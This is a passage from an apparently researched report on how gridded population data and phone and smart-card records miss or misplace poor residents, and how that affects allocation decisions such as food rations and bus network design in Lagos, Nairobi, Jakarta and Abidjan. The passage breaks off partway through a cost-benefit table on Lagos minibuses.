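Measuring these losses requires a count from outside the census. In 2021, researchers used counts by members of Slum Dwellers International, a federation of community groups. Residents walk around their settlement with a GPS device to record its boundary, then mark and count every front door. They ask a sample of households how many people live there and multiply the average by the number of doors. Residents then discuss the result at an open community meeting and agree on a final figure.

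The researchers traced the boundaries of 134 settlements in Lagos, Port Harcourt and Nairobi. After removing those with questionable data, they compared residents' counts for the other 118 with nine gridded population datasets. All nine undercounted, by an average of 2,853 to 7,638 people per settlement, depending on the dataset. The most accurate, the High Resolution Settlement Layer from Facebook and Columbia University, included 39 per cent of the residents in a typical settlement, and the least accurate included 9 per cent. The grids also had no cells dense enough for the most crowded places. By the residents' count, the densest settlement in Nairobi had 34,760 people per 200-metre square, but the highest figure for the city in any of the grids was 14,771 for a square of that size.

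The researchers then estimated the share of Lagos's population living in slums by adding up the grids' population figures inside slum areas mapped from satellite images. The estimates ranged from 1 to 3 per cent. A 2018 household survey, using most of UN-Habitat's definition of a slum household, put the share at 56 per cent.

The grid-based shares are certainly much too low, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the error comes from the grids. The slum map was incomplete and overlapped with only 24 of the 32 Lagos settlements that residents had profiled. The survey also included every household that met the definition, and many of these are in streets that don't look like slums from above.

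The comparison of the 118 settlements relied on residents' own counts, which nobody had verified. Communities use the figures to lobby for services, so they have a reason to overstate them. The counts would have to be about 2.6 times too high in a typical settlement for the best grid to be right. That seems unlikely, but estimates of slum populations sometimes differ this much. For Kibera, a large slum area in Nairobi that was not in the sample, official and scientific sources gave 200,000 residents in 2009, while advocacy groups gave between 500,000 and more than a million. The sample also included only places where the federation is active. The results are therefore good evidence that all nine grids missed a large share of residents, but weaker evidence that the best one missed exactly 61 per cent.

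### Eight other cities and a global slum map

Breuer and colleagues looked for the same problem in eight cities on three continents. They overlaid WorldPop's grid on slum boundaries drawn from satellite images and compared the resulting estimates with 80 published counts of individual slums. On their accuracy score, 100 per cent means the typical estimate matches the published count. Rio de Janeiro scored 59 per cent and Cape Town 34 per cent, while Mumbai, Dhaka, Cairo and Caracas scored between 4 and 13 per cent. Within Cape Town, townships scored 68 per cent but informal settlements scored 24 per cent, probably because census staff find it harder to survey places without a regular layout.

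Published counts vary widely. For Dharavi in Mumbai, they range from 300,000 to a million. For Korail in Dhaka, a survey found 101,000 people in 2005, but the government's slum census found 36,719 in 2014. The grid puts at most 60,000 people in Dharavi and about 8,200 in Korail in 2014, well below even the lowest of these counts. It is therefore much clearer that the grid undercounts these settlements than by how much.

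The errors can be separated in Brazil because its census reports slums as small, separate areas. Breuer and colleagues could therefore compare WorldPop's grid with the census figures its producers had used. In Rio and São Paulo, the grid's count for a typical slum was 85 to 90 per cent of the census count. Spreading a total over cells apparently adds little error when the census areas are small and follow the settlements' boundaries. It probably adds much more in Nigeria, where the producers had only totals for whole local government areas.

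The evidence does not support the paper's further suggestion that official figures omit hundreds of millions of slum dwellers worldwide. The estimate scales up each city's slum population by the shortfalls in individual slums, and in Caracas the median result is more than twice the population of the entire city. Some people missing from a slum's cells may also be counted in neighboring cells, in which case the city's total already includes them.

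Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Geospatial micro-estimates of slum populations in 129 Global South countries*, estimate slum populations without drawing slum boundaries. They trained a model on surveys of more than a million households in 53 countries to predict, from satellite images, the share of households living in slum-like conditions. They then multiplied this share by the GHS-POP population in each 6.7 km-wide cell. In countries left out of the training data, the model explained 45 to 91 per cent of the variation in the surveys, with a median of 85 per cent.

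Li and colleagues estimate that 0.80 billion people, including rural residents, lived in slum-like conditions in 2018. UN-Habitat's figure for 2024 is higher, at 1.16 billion, although it covers only cities. The two figures are hard to compare, partly because Li and colleagues average over several kinds of deprivation, so a household that lacks only one service counts as a fraction of a slum household.

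Because the cells are large, people whom GHS-POP places a few streets from their homes are usually still in the right cell. But people the census missed are missing from this map too. The map also has only about 16 cells for Nairobi, and Li and colleagues warn against using it to plan infrastructure within cities. A ministry could use it to divide a housing budget between regions, but it is too coarse for planning a city's bus routes.

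Data for smaller areas have improved since the 2021 comparison. In March 2026, GRID3 (2026), a project that maps settlements and populations, published open estimates with WorldPop for 49 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. There are also more global maps of buildings. *Global Building Area Estimation Products* (Lahrichi, Allabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with hand-drawn building outlines and found that most were significantly less accurate in dense urban areas. Testing has also become more systematic. *Advances in producing and evaluating gridded population data* (Uhl, Schiavina and colleagues, 2026) describes how the European Commission now checks its grids against those that national census agencies publish. These checks can reveal people placed in the wrong cells, but not people the census missed.

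### The dispute over rural villages

Independent counts are even scarcer in remote villages. Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025), in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, found some in the records of dam projects. When a new reservoir floods a valley, its residents have to move, and dam authorities usually count them in order to pay compensation. For 307 reservoirs in 35 countries, the researchers added up the population that each of five gridded datasets showed in the flooded area 5 to 9 years before the dam was completed. The reservoir outlines were on average 18.8 per cent too small, so the researchers multiplied each sum by 1.23.

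The grids contained far fewer people than the authorities had resettled. The shortfall was 53 per cent for WorldPop, between 65 and 68 per cent for three other grids, and 84 per cent for GHS-POP. WorldPop's shortfall fell from about 80 per cent in 2000 to 32 per cent in 2010, the last year the data covered. Because all five grids fell short, Láng-Ritter and colleagues suspected their common source, national censuses, and asked whether estimates of the world's population might be too low.

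In their reply to the dam study, Uhl, Thomson and colleagues reject this conclusion. They belong to a network of grid producers and users, and several of them work on the grids in question. Their main objection is that reservoirs are a special case. Producers often make a grid for an earlier year with a recent map of lakes and rivers. If a dam flooded a valley in 2008, this map shows water there, so the grid for 2000 has no residents in the valley. Data on buildings have a similar flaw, because they generally omit houses that have since been demolished or flooded. The villagers are still in the census total, but the model places them in nearby cells, so Uhl, Thomson and colleagues argue that the study confuses "missing data" with "misplaced data".

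WorldPop's summary of the reply adds that the differences between the datasets largely disappear when the analysis includes the land within 5 km of each reservoir. This is consistent with the grids showing these villagers nearby, but it does not rule out a census undercount, since grids that use the same censuses would match even if those censuses missed people. The summary also estimates that displacement by reservoirs affects 1.2 to 1.9 per cent of the world's rural population.

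In a separate comment, *Billions uncounted?*, Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026) calculate that the reported shortfalls for 2010 would imply 1 to 2.6 billion uncounted people if they applied to all rural areas. They doubt this and point to problems with the test, including its timing and its sample. Germany's Brombachsee reservoir took almost 30 years to complete, and its builders bought the affected settlements early on, so the residents had left long before the year the study examined. China has 203 of the 307 sites, and without them WorldPop's shortfall rises from 53 to 71 per cent, while that of another grid, GRUMP, falls from 67 to 12 per cent. The average over all five grids barely changes, but the ranking that Láng-Ritter and colleagues had used to recommend WorldPop changes.

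As a third objection, Koebe and colleagues note that percentage errors are misleading for tiny places, such as a German site with about 13 residents. This weakens the results for countries with only a few small sites. It has little effect on the study's headline figures, because the researchers calculated them from the total number of people at all sites, to which a village of 13 adds very little.

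The two sides are now closer than their papers suggest. In a note added to Aalto University's *“Significant proportion” of world’s rural population missing from global estimates, says study*, the dam study's researchers accept that people whom the grids put in the wrong place may still be in the census. The study is therefore poor evidence that censuses miss half of all rural people. It shows that a grid can be badly wrong about a particular valley, and this probably happens away from reservoirs too. Koebe and colleagues write that grids typically assign the residents of small rural settlements to larger ones nearby, and that some of their group had found similar problems in the forests of Colombia. The estimate of less than 2 per cent covers only people displaced by reservoirs, not villages that the grids misplace for other reasons.

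### Why a wrong location still matters

If a population grid shows a villager 4 km from home, the national total stays the same, but an optimizer that compares cells can reach a different decision. Suppose a ministry can pave only one of two roads, either to a village of 600 people or to a neighbourhood of 500 on the edge of a town, and wants to serve as many residents as possible. If the grid omits 80 of the villagers, the recorded figures are 520 and 500, and the village still gets its road. But if the grid places those 80 people in the town neighbourhood, the figures are 520 and 580, and the optimizer chooses the town. Misplacing people can do more harm than omitting them because it also inflates the count for the place competing with theirs.

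An auditor would have trouble noticing this error, because the cells add up to 1,100 people, which matches the census.

The harm from counting people in the wrong place depends on the size of the area that each decision covers. A ministry that sends vaccines to whole districts can use a population grid with errors of a few kilometres, since most misplaced people are still counted in their own district. The same grid may be useless for deciding where in the district to put a clinic, especially if patients have to walk there. Much smaller errors can harm residents of informal settlements, because a grid may show them across the street in a neighbourhood that already has a bus stop.

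### India's food rations and the 2011 census

An old census can also affect an allocation directly, without any grid. India's National Food Security Act of 2013 provides subsidized grain for up to 75 per cent of the rural population and 50 per cent of the urban population. The government calculates how many people that covers from the latest published census, which is still the 2011 one.

Suppose two states each had 10 million rural residents in 2011 and a ceiling of 75 per cent, or 7.5 million people. If one has since grown to 11 million and the other to 13 million, the same 7.5 million places now cover 68 per cent of rural residents in the first state and 58 per cent in the second. A family in the faster-growing state could have complete and accurate papers and still be left off the list, because the ceiling is still based on the 2011 population.

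A draft amendment to the act would give the poorest cardholders 7 kg of grain per person, up to 35 kg per family, instead of a flat 35 kg per family, according to Shagun in *India’s poorest ration-card holders may see cereal quota tied to family size*. A family of four would lose 7 kg, while a family of eight would still have less than 4.4 kg per person. Critics also object that the draft leaves the outdated coverage in place.

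The next census was due in 2021, but the government postponed it. In Hindustan Times' *Gap in counting Indians left epistemic void* (2026), former census commissioner C. Chandramouli criticizes the long gap between censuses. The population count is under way in four states and will run there until 4 January 2027, followed by revisions from 5 to 9 January, according to Hindustan Times' *Census 2027* (2026). The government brought the count forward in these states, which have upcoming elections. The Pioneer's *Census 2027 has got totally perverted, intent dubious, says Congress* (2026) cites a media report that this decision and several new questions have made some former census officials worry about data quality.

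New totals would allow the government to raise the ceiling, but Outlook India's *Census 2027 To Drop Separate 'Beggars And Vagrants' Category* (2026) reports that the new tables will no longer count beggars and vagrants separately. An official who wants to know what share of them receives rations will have no current census figure to compare with the number of ration cards.

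## Designing bus networks from phone and smart-card records

Population grids estimate where people live, but a bus planner also needs to know where they go. Cities can interview households about their travel, though many fast-growing cities lack the money and staff to do this. Phone and smart-card records are a cheaper substitute, because companies already store where people make calls and tap their cards.

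### From records to routes

Planning a network by algorithm takes three steps. The planner divides the city into cells and builds a table of how many trips people make from each cell to every other. Next comes an estimate of how travellers value the features of a bus trip, such as minutes of waiting, minutes on board and transfers between buses. Finally, an optimizer searches for the network N with the largest total benefit:

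W(N) = sum over all pairs of cells (o, d) of T(o, d) × U(o, d, N)

Here T(o, d) is the number of trips from cell o to cell d in the table, and U(o, d, N) is the average benefit to a traveller who makes that trip when the network is N. This objective is utilitarian, meaning all welfare weights are 1.

People can be missing from T, U or both. T leaves out commuters whose phones are not in the data. It also leaves out people who stay at home for lack of a bus, because it counts only trips that people already make. Planners estimate U from riders whose reactions to past service changes were recorded, then apply it to everyone else. Errors in T and U affect the search results, and the search can add another error. If it compares only a list of candidate routes, a street that none of them passes cannot get a bus.

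### AllAboard in Abidjan

IBM's AllAboard project of 2013 was an early attempt to plan bus routes from phone records. The phone company Orange had opened call detail records from Ivory Coast to researchers. According to *An Automated Social Graph De-anonymization Technique* (2014), they covered 2.5 billion calls and texts among around 5 million customers, a quarter of the country's population, between December 2011 and April 2012. *Can Fires, Night Lights, and Mobile Phones reveal behavioral fingerprints* (2015) describes one file that followed 50,000 randomly sampled customers for two weeks at a time. It recorded the location of a phone mast, and only when a customer used the phone. Innovation Village's *Mobile phones used to route transport network re routed in Abidjan* reports that IBM used two weeks of movements by a subset of Orange's customers.

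Abidjan, the largest city in Ivory Coast, had 539 large buses, 5,000 minibuses and 11,000 shared taxis (BBC, *Mobile phone data redraws bus routes in Africa*). The optimizer compared 65 possible changes to the bus network and selected two new routes and one extension (Nettler, 2013, *Cutting Edge Project Uses Cell Phone Data to Plan Bus Routes*). *AllAboard* (Berlingerio, Calabrese and colleagues, 2014) predicts that these changes would shorten journey times across the system by 10 per cent. The project was only a research exercise, and IBM's Olivier Verscheure told the BBC that the team could have done much more if it had been able to merge the phone data with city data such as bus timetables.

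Call records have a clear advantage over ticket sales because they include trips in places with no buses. Francesco Calabrese, who worked on the project, told ITWeb Africa that the records revealed large numbers of people making such trips. But the records covered only Orange customers, so they left out people without phones and customers of other phone companies.

Leaving three quarters of the population out of the data did not necessarily make the plan worse. Only the ratios between effective weights affect a decision, so the same routes would have come out best if Orange customers travelled like everyone else. Whether they did cannot be determined from the call records. In *Robust transit line planning based on demand estimates obtained from mobile phones*, Lee and Nair (2021) returned to Abidjan with a method that allows for errors in such estimates. A later section covers this approach.

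### What Jakarta's riders want from a bus

A much larger study comes from Jakarta, where the public operator TransJakarta runs the world's largest bus rapid transit (BRT) system. BRT buses have their own lanes and stop at enclosed shelters, while the operator's ordinary buses share the road with other traffic. Between January 2016 and February 2020, TransJakarta tripled its routes and doubled its buses. In *Optimal Public Transportation Networks* (2023; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2026), Kreindler, Gaduh and colleagues used the launch of 93 routes to learn what passengers value. They combined more than 500 million card taps with smartphone location data, which also covers trips by people who never take the bus.

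In *The impact of operational quality in public transportation*, Gaduh, Graff and colleagues (2023) compared pairs of places that gained a better connection with pairs that did not. When a new route let passengers travel without changing buses but took about as long as before, ridership between the two places rose by 16 per cent. Ridership rose by 27 per cent if the direct route was also faster, and by 9 per cent if a direct bus already existed and the new route only added more buses.

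These responses reveal how passengers trade waiting against riding. In the study's demand model, the benefit of travel option k is

uₖ = vₖ − αwₖ

where vₖ reflects features such as time on board, wₖ is the wait for the next vehicle, and α measures how much the traveller dislikes each minute of waiting. The wait is random, and the traveller takes whichever option turns out best. The model also allows for inattention. A traveller who notices each passing bus with a probability of one half behaves as if that bus came about 31 per cent less often.

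The researchers then chose the values of α and the other parameters that best reproduced the increases in ridership. Commuters were 2.4 to 4.2 times as sensitive to waiting as to time on the bus, so cutting a wait by 5 minutes is worth as much to them as cutting the ride by 12 to 21 minutes. Their aversion to waiting was stronger on ordinary routes than on BRT. Passengers had no measurable dislike of transfers beyond the time transfers take. This matters for the design because a network that relies on transfers can reach more places with the same number of buses.

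### Searching for better networks

Kreindler and colleagues divided greater Jakarta into squares 2 km wide and estimated how long a bus would take between neighbouring squares, including those that no bus yet connected. There are far too many possible networks to check one by one, so they used simulated annealing, an algorithm that starts with some network, tries a random change and calculates the total benefit. It keeps changes that raise the total and, especially early on, some that lower it, because otherwise it could get stuck at a mediocre network that no single change improves. Buses that carry more than 84 people incur a penalty.

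Many different networks produce nearly the same benefit, so the study treats the optimum as a distribution of good networks and samples from it by running the search 200 times. The table compares the average sampled network with the real one, using figures from the study's online appendix, *TJ Optimal Networks Paper Appendix*.

| | Actual network | Average optimal network |
|---|---|---|
| Grid cells with a bus stop | 42% | 66% |
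| Pairs of cells connected by bus | 12% | 39% |
| Connected pairs with a direct bus | 21% | 12% |
| Total length | 544 km | 714 km |

Duarte, who summarized the study for Harvard, reports that ridership would rise by 64 per cent. Gaduh and colleagues estimate that the welfare gain would equal cutting 23 minutes from every current bus user's travel time. *What Jakarta Can Teach Us About Public Transportation* (Hernandez and Gaduh, 2025) gives the same coverage figures as the 2023 draft, 66 and 42 per cent, so they did not change before the journal conditionally accepted the paper. The 42 per cent figure is now out of date because the real network has grown since the study period (ANTARA, *Transjakarta seen driving Rp738 billion boost to Jakarta's economy*, 2026).

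### Why the optimizer extended coverage

Jakarta's actual bus network had too many buses in central areas, and a utilitarian optimizer, which maximizes total benefit, spread them out. Kreindler and colleagues found no conflict between efficiency and a wider distribution of service, even though passengers dislike waiting, which is a reason to concentrate buses on a few frequent routes.

Adding a bus to a frequent route saves very little time. Suppose a central route has 20 buses an hour and 7,000 daily passengers, and a route on the outskirts has 2 buses an hour and 1,000 daily passengers. If the average wait is 60 minutes divided by the number of buses per hour, a 21st bus in the centre cuts the wait from 3 minutes to about 2.86 and saves passengers a total of about 1,000 minutes a day. A third bus on the outskirts cuts the wait from 30 minutes to 20 and saves a total of 10,000 minutes a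 day.

This difference is so large that the outskirts would still get the bus if half their passengers were missing from the data. They would lose it only if fewer than about 100 of the 1,000 were recorded. Where a city has neglected an area badly enough, even an optimizer with poor data can improve on the existing routes, and a planner who held off until the data were complete would leave those passengers waiting half an hour. The earlier two-district example had the opposite outcome because the optimizer had no existing network to improve on and its data included only a tenth of one district's commuters.

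The Jakarta finding, however, is about places, not directly about their residents' incomes. Hernandez and Gaduh report that access to public transport would improve by 18 per cent, much less than the 57 per cent increase in the number of places with a stop. The newly covered places therefore probably account for relatively few of the trips in the data. Residents of some may have little need to travel, while those in others may travel without a smartphone or stay at home because there is no bus.

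### Whose cards and phones the study used

The optimizer designs the network around trips recorded by smartphones, but the estimates of what passengers want come mainly from smart-card records. A passenger who has a smartphone but pays cash can therefore count fully in the trip data without affecting the estimated preferences.

Passengers on the ordinary buses often pay cash to an attendant, who then taps their own card on the reader. This happened in 57 per cent of transactions on those buses in 2019. An attendant's card travels on the same bus all day, so its taps can't be used to trace any one passenger's journey, and the researchers removed such cards from the data. The removed cards accounted for 63.2 per cent of transactions on ordinary buses but only 2.1 per cent at BRT shelters. The researchers also left out 15 ordinary routes for payment-related reasons, including a lack of detailed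 data from one of the banks that issue the cards.

The researchers included cash passengers in the ridership totals by scaling up the remaining cards, assuming that cardholders travel like everyone else. If they do not, the totals may misrepresent where and when cash passengers travel. Most passengers also do not have to tap when they get off, so an algorithm often infers their destination from where they next tap in. This works well for somebody who uses the same card every day, but it cannot be used to check where cash passengers go.

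The study's appendix offers some evidence that richer and poorer passengers respond differently to service changes. It splits the places where trips begin into two groups by poverty rate. A new direct BRT connection that was no faster than the old one raised ridership by about 24 per cent from less poor areas, but only 13 per cent from poorer ones. When ordinary routes got extra buses, ridership from poorer areas more than doubled, while the estimated 39 per cent increase from other areas was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Few people had used these routes before, which makes percentage changes large, and poorer areas may have started with worse service, so the results do not prove that poor passengers have different preferences. But the demand model has separate waiting parameters for BRT and ordinary buses, not for rich and poor riders, so it would miss such differences if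 they exist.

An error in the waiting parameter would affect the shape of the network. According to the same appendix, a stronger dislike of waiting makes the optimal network cover fewer places, because the optimizer reserves buses for frequent service. So the best network should reach even further than the study suggests if cash passengers mind waiting less than card holders do, and should be somewhat more concentrated if they mind it more.

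The smartphone data have a different gap. Kreindler and colleagues compared the number of devices with the population in 538 neighbourhoods and found slightly lower coverage in dense and poor ones. They scaled the device counts up to the area's population over the age of 15, about 14 million, but used the same factor for every neighbourhood. This corrects the total but leaves residents of dense and poor neighbourhoods slightly underweighted. This gap in the Jakarta data is less worrying than the gaps in the population grids of Lagos or Nairobi.

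The trip data also include only journeys between places where a phone stops repeatedly. This removes a lot of noise, but it may also exclude some journeys by hawkers who work on a different street each day.

### Minibuses as part of the alternative

Privately provided public transport, often minibuses, carries hundreds of millions of city dwellers in poor countries (Kreindler 2024, *The Connected city*). Smartphone data can include these passengers, which makes such data much better than card taps for planning in a city full of minibuses. However, the data show only that a phone moved between two places, not whether its owner travelled by minibus, motorbike or private car.

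The Jakarta model assumes that other ways of travelling stay the same when TransJakarta adds a route. In the model, a new route can attract minibus passengers, but the minibuses still run as often as before. This simplification does little harm if most new bus passengers used to ride their own motorbikes. If they came from minibuses, the operators might cut their service, and passengers whom the new bus does not reach would be worse off. The welfare calculation would not include this loss or the drivers' lost income.

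Gaduh and colleagues did not find that new routes increased total trips in the city. They infer that the new bus passengers had switched from other, mostly private, transport, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that bus ridership rose. In one version of the analysis, which uses 500-metre squares, the estimated effect of a faster direct BRT route on total trips was a 5 per cent rise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 11 per cent to a rise of about 23 per cent. Some of the new passengers could therefore be people who previously did not travel. They would gain from a wider network, but they have no weight in the table of existing trips.

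*Optimal Transit Networks in Developing Countries* (Juarez, Mosqueda and Zárate, 2026) instead includes informal transport in the planner's decision. For each connection, the planner can choose public mass transit, which is expensive to build but costs little per additional passenger, or minibuses, which need little investment but cost more per passenger and burden others. The planner can therefore find that minibuses are the best way to serve a neighbourhood, rather than treating it as a gap in the bus network. The next section uses evidence from Lagos to show what can happen to minibus service when public buses arrive.

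### How phone users' travel differs

Whether these omissions matter depends on how differently the missing people travel. Milusheva, Björkegren and Viotti (2021), in *Assessing Bias in Smartphone Mobility Estimates in Low Income Countries*, studied this with call detail records from a major phone operator in Uganda. The records cover both smartphones and basic phones, so the researchers could examine what errors would come from using smartphone data alone. Smartphone owners in Uganda are richer and better educated, and more likely to live in dense urban areas.

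In February 2020, before the pandemic restrictions, the two groups' trips between counties were broadly similar, but trips to the capital, Kampala, made up 10 per cent of smartphone users' trips and only 4 per cent of basic-phone users'. Smartphone users were also much less likely to travel within the Eastern region. The study's best-known figure, a gap of about 40 per cent, describes something else. When the government imposed a lockdown, smartphone users reduced their travel by about 40 per cent more than basic-phone users did, as the researchers explain in the World Bank's *Can we trust smartphone mobility estimates in low-income countries?*

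The difference in trips to Kampala would distort the table of trips, T, in the planner's objective. The lockdown result is a reason for caution about U, because it shows that two groups can respond very differently to the same change. The groups may differ much less in their response to a new bus, since a lockdown is an extreme case and many richer people could probably work from home.

The researchers studying Uganda did not know which model of phone each customer had, so they classified people by how often they generated data records. Some light smartphone users probably ended up in the basic-phone group. Frequent phone users also look more mobile than they are, because their phones have more chances to be recorded in a new place. The researchers sampled the records to reduce this bias. Ugandans without a phone were not in the data.

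Household surveys can include people who don't use phones. Hosner, Strain-Fajth and Lefebvre analysed surveys from Haiti (2016–17), seven provinces of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (2021) and Ghana (2022) for Flowminder, a foundation that works with phone data (*Bias estimates for MPD-derived mobility statistics in low-and middle-income countries*, 2025). In Ghana, 50.9 per cent of phone users had at some point moved home within the country, compared with 34.7 per cent of non-users. The figures were 51.3 and 38.3 per cent in Haiti, and 42.9 and 40.1 per cent in the Congolese provinces. Across the three countries, phone users were more mobile on 13 of 15 indicators, and most of these differences remained after the researchers accounted for region and social background.

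They define the bias of a phone-based statistic as the average among phone users minus the average among everyone. If a share c of the population uses phones, this equals

(1 − c) × (average among users − average among non-users)

The Ghanaian difference of 16.2 percentage points would therefore produce a bias of about 3 points in a district where 80 per cent of people use phones, but almost 10 points where 40 per cent do. Local biases can be much larger than the national one, even when the national bias is small. For five indicators in Ghana, the biases ranged from −1 to +18 points across regions and from −6 to +31 points across districts. Some of the spread across districts may be due to chance, since each district's estimate uses only a small part of the survey.

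These surveys covered moving house and spending months away, not daily commuting. They are good evidence that phone users are not representative of travellers, but they do not measure how many bus trips a planner would miss.

### Which way the routes would move

The direction of the error depends on how the planner accounts for the missing people. Suppose an informal settlement and a wealthier district each have 10,000 adults. In the settlement, 4,000 of them use phones, and in the wealthier district 9,000 do. Phone users make two trips a day and non-users make one. As in the earlier two-district example, each district's benefit depends on the logarithm of its number of buses, so the optimizer divides 100 buses in proportion to trips.

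| Table of trips | Trips, settlement | Trips, wealthier district | Buses, settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 14,000 | 19,000 | 42 |
| Phone users only | 8,000 | 18,000 | 31 |
| Phone users, scaled up to each district's population | 20,000 | 20,000 | 50 |

Using the phone data without adjustment moves 11 buses from the settlement to the wealthier district. Multiplying both districts' trips by the same number, as the Jakarta study did with its devices, would not move any of them back. If the planner instead scales each district's trips up to its own population, the settlement gets 8 buses too many, because the calculation treats its 6,000 non-users as if they travelled as much as their neighbours with phones.

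Giving the settlement 50 buses may be less of a mistake than it seems. If residents without phones travel less because they have no convenient bus, their current trips understate what they would gain from one.

Scaling up recorded trips to match the true total can still send the extra buses to the wrong destinations. Suppose smartphone users and basic-phone users in Uganda each made half of all trips between counties. Trips to Kampala would then be 7 per cent of the total, while a planner with only smartphone data would estimate 10 per cent. Counting every smartphone trip twice would correct the total but leave the estimate for Kampala at 10 per cent. The planner would run too many coaches to the capital and too few between towns in the Eastern region.

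## Informal minibus drivers in the costs and benefits of public transit

The model behind the Jakarta network assumed that minibuses would run as often as before once new public buses arrived. Four economists measured what happened to minibus service when new public buses arrived in Lagos, the largest city in sub-Saharan Africa. Private minibuses, which residents call danfo, carried 62 per cent of the city's motorized trips in 2009, while public buses carried 5 per cent. Between 2019 and 2022, the state government put 820 large buses on 64 new routes. Passengers on these buses pay by tapping a card, so the government has a record of every boarding. It had no records of minibus trips, or even an accurate map of minibus routes.

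A planner with only the fare-card data could count the people who board the new buses, but could not tell whether minibuses then left less often or charged less, or how much income their drivers lost.

### Recording the minibus network

Björkegren, Duhaut and colleagues (2025) had to collect most of their own data for *Public and Private Transit*. A mapping firm sent staff with GPS trackers to find and ride minibus routes, and they recorded 759 routes totaling nearly 30,000 km. Other staff stood at the start of 278 routes in 13 rounds between October 2020 and December 2021, noting fares, departures and the number of minibuses in the queue. Interviewers also recruited 854 drivers for a five-round survey.

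Drivers are hard to re-interview because they have no fixed workplace and work irregular hours. The interviewers reached 82 per cent of them for at least one follow-up, but only 34 per cent for all four. They also met too few of the drivers who often skip the terminals and pick up passengers along the road. To correct for this, the economists asked each driver how often they worked this way and gave more weight to those who did it a lot.

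The government changed its plans for opening routes many times during the study. Only 13 of the 35 public routes that opened in those months were ones the economists had chosen to observe, so the estimates for routes with new buses come from a small sample.

### How a minibus fills

At a terminal, drivers line up and passengers board the first minibus in the queue. Minibuses usually have 14 seats, and 96 per cent leave only when full. At least one minibus was already waiting in 91 per cent of observations, and the average queue was almost five minibuses. Passengers therefore usually wait for the minibus to fill, not for one to arrive.

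Suppose a minibus with n seats is always waiting and a passengers arrive per minute. A new passenger finds the minibus half full on average, so her expected wait is

(n/2 − 1) ÷ a

A driver who joins the queue behind N other minibuses waits for all of them to fill, and then for his own:

(N + 1) × n ÷ a

Minibuses in Lagos left every 8 minutes on average. With 14 seats each, this works out to 1.75 passengers a minute, an average passenger wait of 3.4 minutes, and a 48-minute wait for a driver with five minibuses ahead of him. If a fifth of the passengers switch to a public bus, each minibus takes 10 minutes to fill. The remaining passengers then wait 4.3 minutes on average, and the driver waits an hour.

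More minibuses in the queue would not help these passengers, because departures depend on how fast passengers arrive. A driver who switches routes shortens the queue for drivers on the old route but lengthens it for drivers on the new one. Switching within a terminal is fairly easy, but moving to a new terminal costs a driver about ₦15,500 in registration fees, or three days' income, paid to the drivers' association that runs it. These associations also set fares.

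### What changed when public buses arrived

The economists sorted minibus routes by their overlap with the new network. A *served* route shares both its endpoints with a new public route, and a *connected* route shares one. The remaining routes share neither.

Minibus departures fell by 22 per cent on served routes relative to other routes from the same terminal, in the economists' preferred estimate (0.221 log points, or about 20 per cent in exact terms). Estimates with fewer controls ranged from 11 to 21 per cent. Drivers whose main route gained a public bus made about 1.5 fewer trips a day, compared with an average of 9.6. They also became 11.6 percentage points more likely to switch to another route at the same terminal.

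These switches complicate the comparison because they also change conditions on the benchmark routes. Björkegren and colleagues therefore also compared served routes with routes at terminals that had no new buses. In this comparison, departures on served routes fell by 16 per cent, with a wider margin of error, and fares fell by about 10 per cent. *Private Sector Responses to Public Transit Initiatives* (2025), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the corresponding changes on connected routes: driver queues grew by 14 per cent, fares fell by 8 per cent and departures rose by only 1 per cent.

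The first comparison had found no clear effect on fares. That would be expected if fares fell on both served and connected routes, because comparing the two hides most of the drop.

In October 2020, during protests against police violence, a crowd burned down a terminal where eight public routes were about to open, and the government cancelled them. If minibus departures were falling on the chosen routes for a reason unrelated to the new public service, they should also have fallen on these eight, but they did not. The economists also found no drop on routes that the government had planned and then dropped for operational reasons.

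Public buses did not make up for the lost minibus departures. They left only about once an hour at peak times and less often at midday. Their stops were also on average 180 metres from the minibus stops, so passengers had to choose which service to wait for instead of taking whichever came first.

### What a minute of waiting costs

Passengers on served routes waited longer but may have paid less. To find out which mattered more to them, the economists ran an experiment with 640 commuters near 18 bus stops between June and August 2023.

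Each commuter could check in at the stop on weekday mornings by texting a code that changed every minute on an enumerator's screen. The system replied with a small payment in phone credit and a random offer, such as ₦150 for waiting another 10 minutes. To accept, the commuter waited and texted the new code. *Pre-Analysis Plan* (Björkegren, Duhaut and colleagues, 2023) described this design before the experiment began. The researchers chose text messages because they work on any mobile phone. Recruiters visited people at home at weekends, since people hurrying at a bus stop are unlikely to stop for a survey.

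Commuters expected to travel on 91 per cent of weekdays in the first week, but checked in on 55 per cent. They probably skipped the days when they were most rushed, so the data are missing not at random. An analyst who ignores this gets a value of ₦8.33 per minute, based mostly on days when people had time to spare.

The correction relies on a second random payment. Some commuters received ₦200 for checking in and others ₦400, ₦700 or ₦1,000. Those paid more checked in more often, presumably including on some of their rushed days, and accepted fewer of the offers to wait. A statistical model uses this pattern to estimate how the days without a check-in differ from the rest. The corrected value is ₦18.94 per minute, or $1.42 an hour, so the naive estimate is 56 per cent too low.

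Economists also commonly ask people to choose between imaginary trips with different prices and waits. The same commuters' answers to such questions implied a value of ₦46.46 per minute, 145 per cent above the corrected figure.

The corrected figure is surprisingly high, at 2.9 times the commuters' average wage. The uncorrected figure is 1.3 times the wage, which is closer to a common benchmark. Somebody who has just received ₦1,000 may care less about another ₦150, which would also lower acceptance among people with high check-in payments. The model would then wrongly count the lower acceptance as evidence of rushed days. But with so many days missing, the uncorrected figure is hard to defend as a value for the average commute.

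Other recent estimates come from US ride-hailing apps, whose data show how customers trade price against waiting time. Few people waiting for a danfo use such an app or own the phone it requires. The timing of requests also biases the data. If people call a car when they are late, the app records too many rushed moments, whereas the uncorrected Lagos experiment recorded too few. Reweighting app users to match the city's incomes would not remove this bias. Income mattered fairly little among Lagos minibus commuters, with those above the median valuing a minute at ₦20.62 and those below it at ₦18.17.

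### Gains to commuters and losses to drivers

Björkegren and colleagues infer the value of the new buses from how many people chose them. If a share s of travellers on a route takes the public bus, the average gain per traveller is

ln(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ k

where k measures how strongly travellers respond to price. The estimate of k is 0.0021 per naira, so a public bus that attracts a tenth of travellers is worth about ₦50 to the average traveller on that route. The economists estimated k from price changes on public buses, where card taps record the response. If minibus passengers are more sensitive to price than card holders are, the method overstates the gain.

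They then add the effects of longer waits and lower fares on people who still use minibuses.

| | $ million a month |
|---|---|
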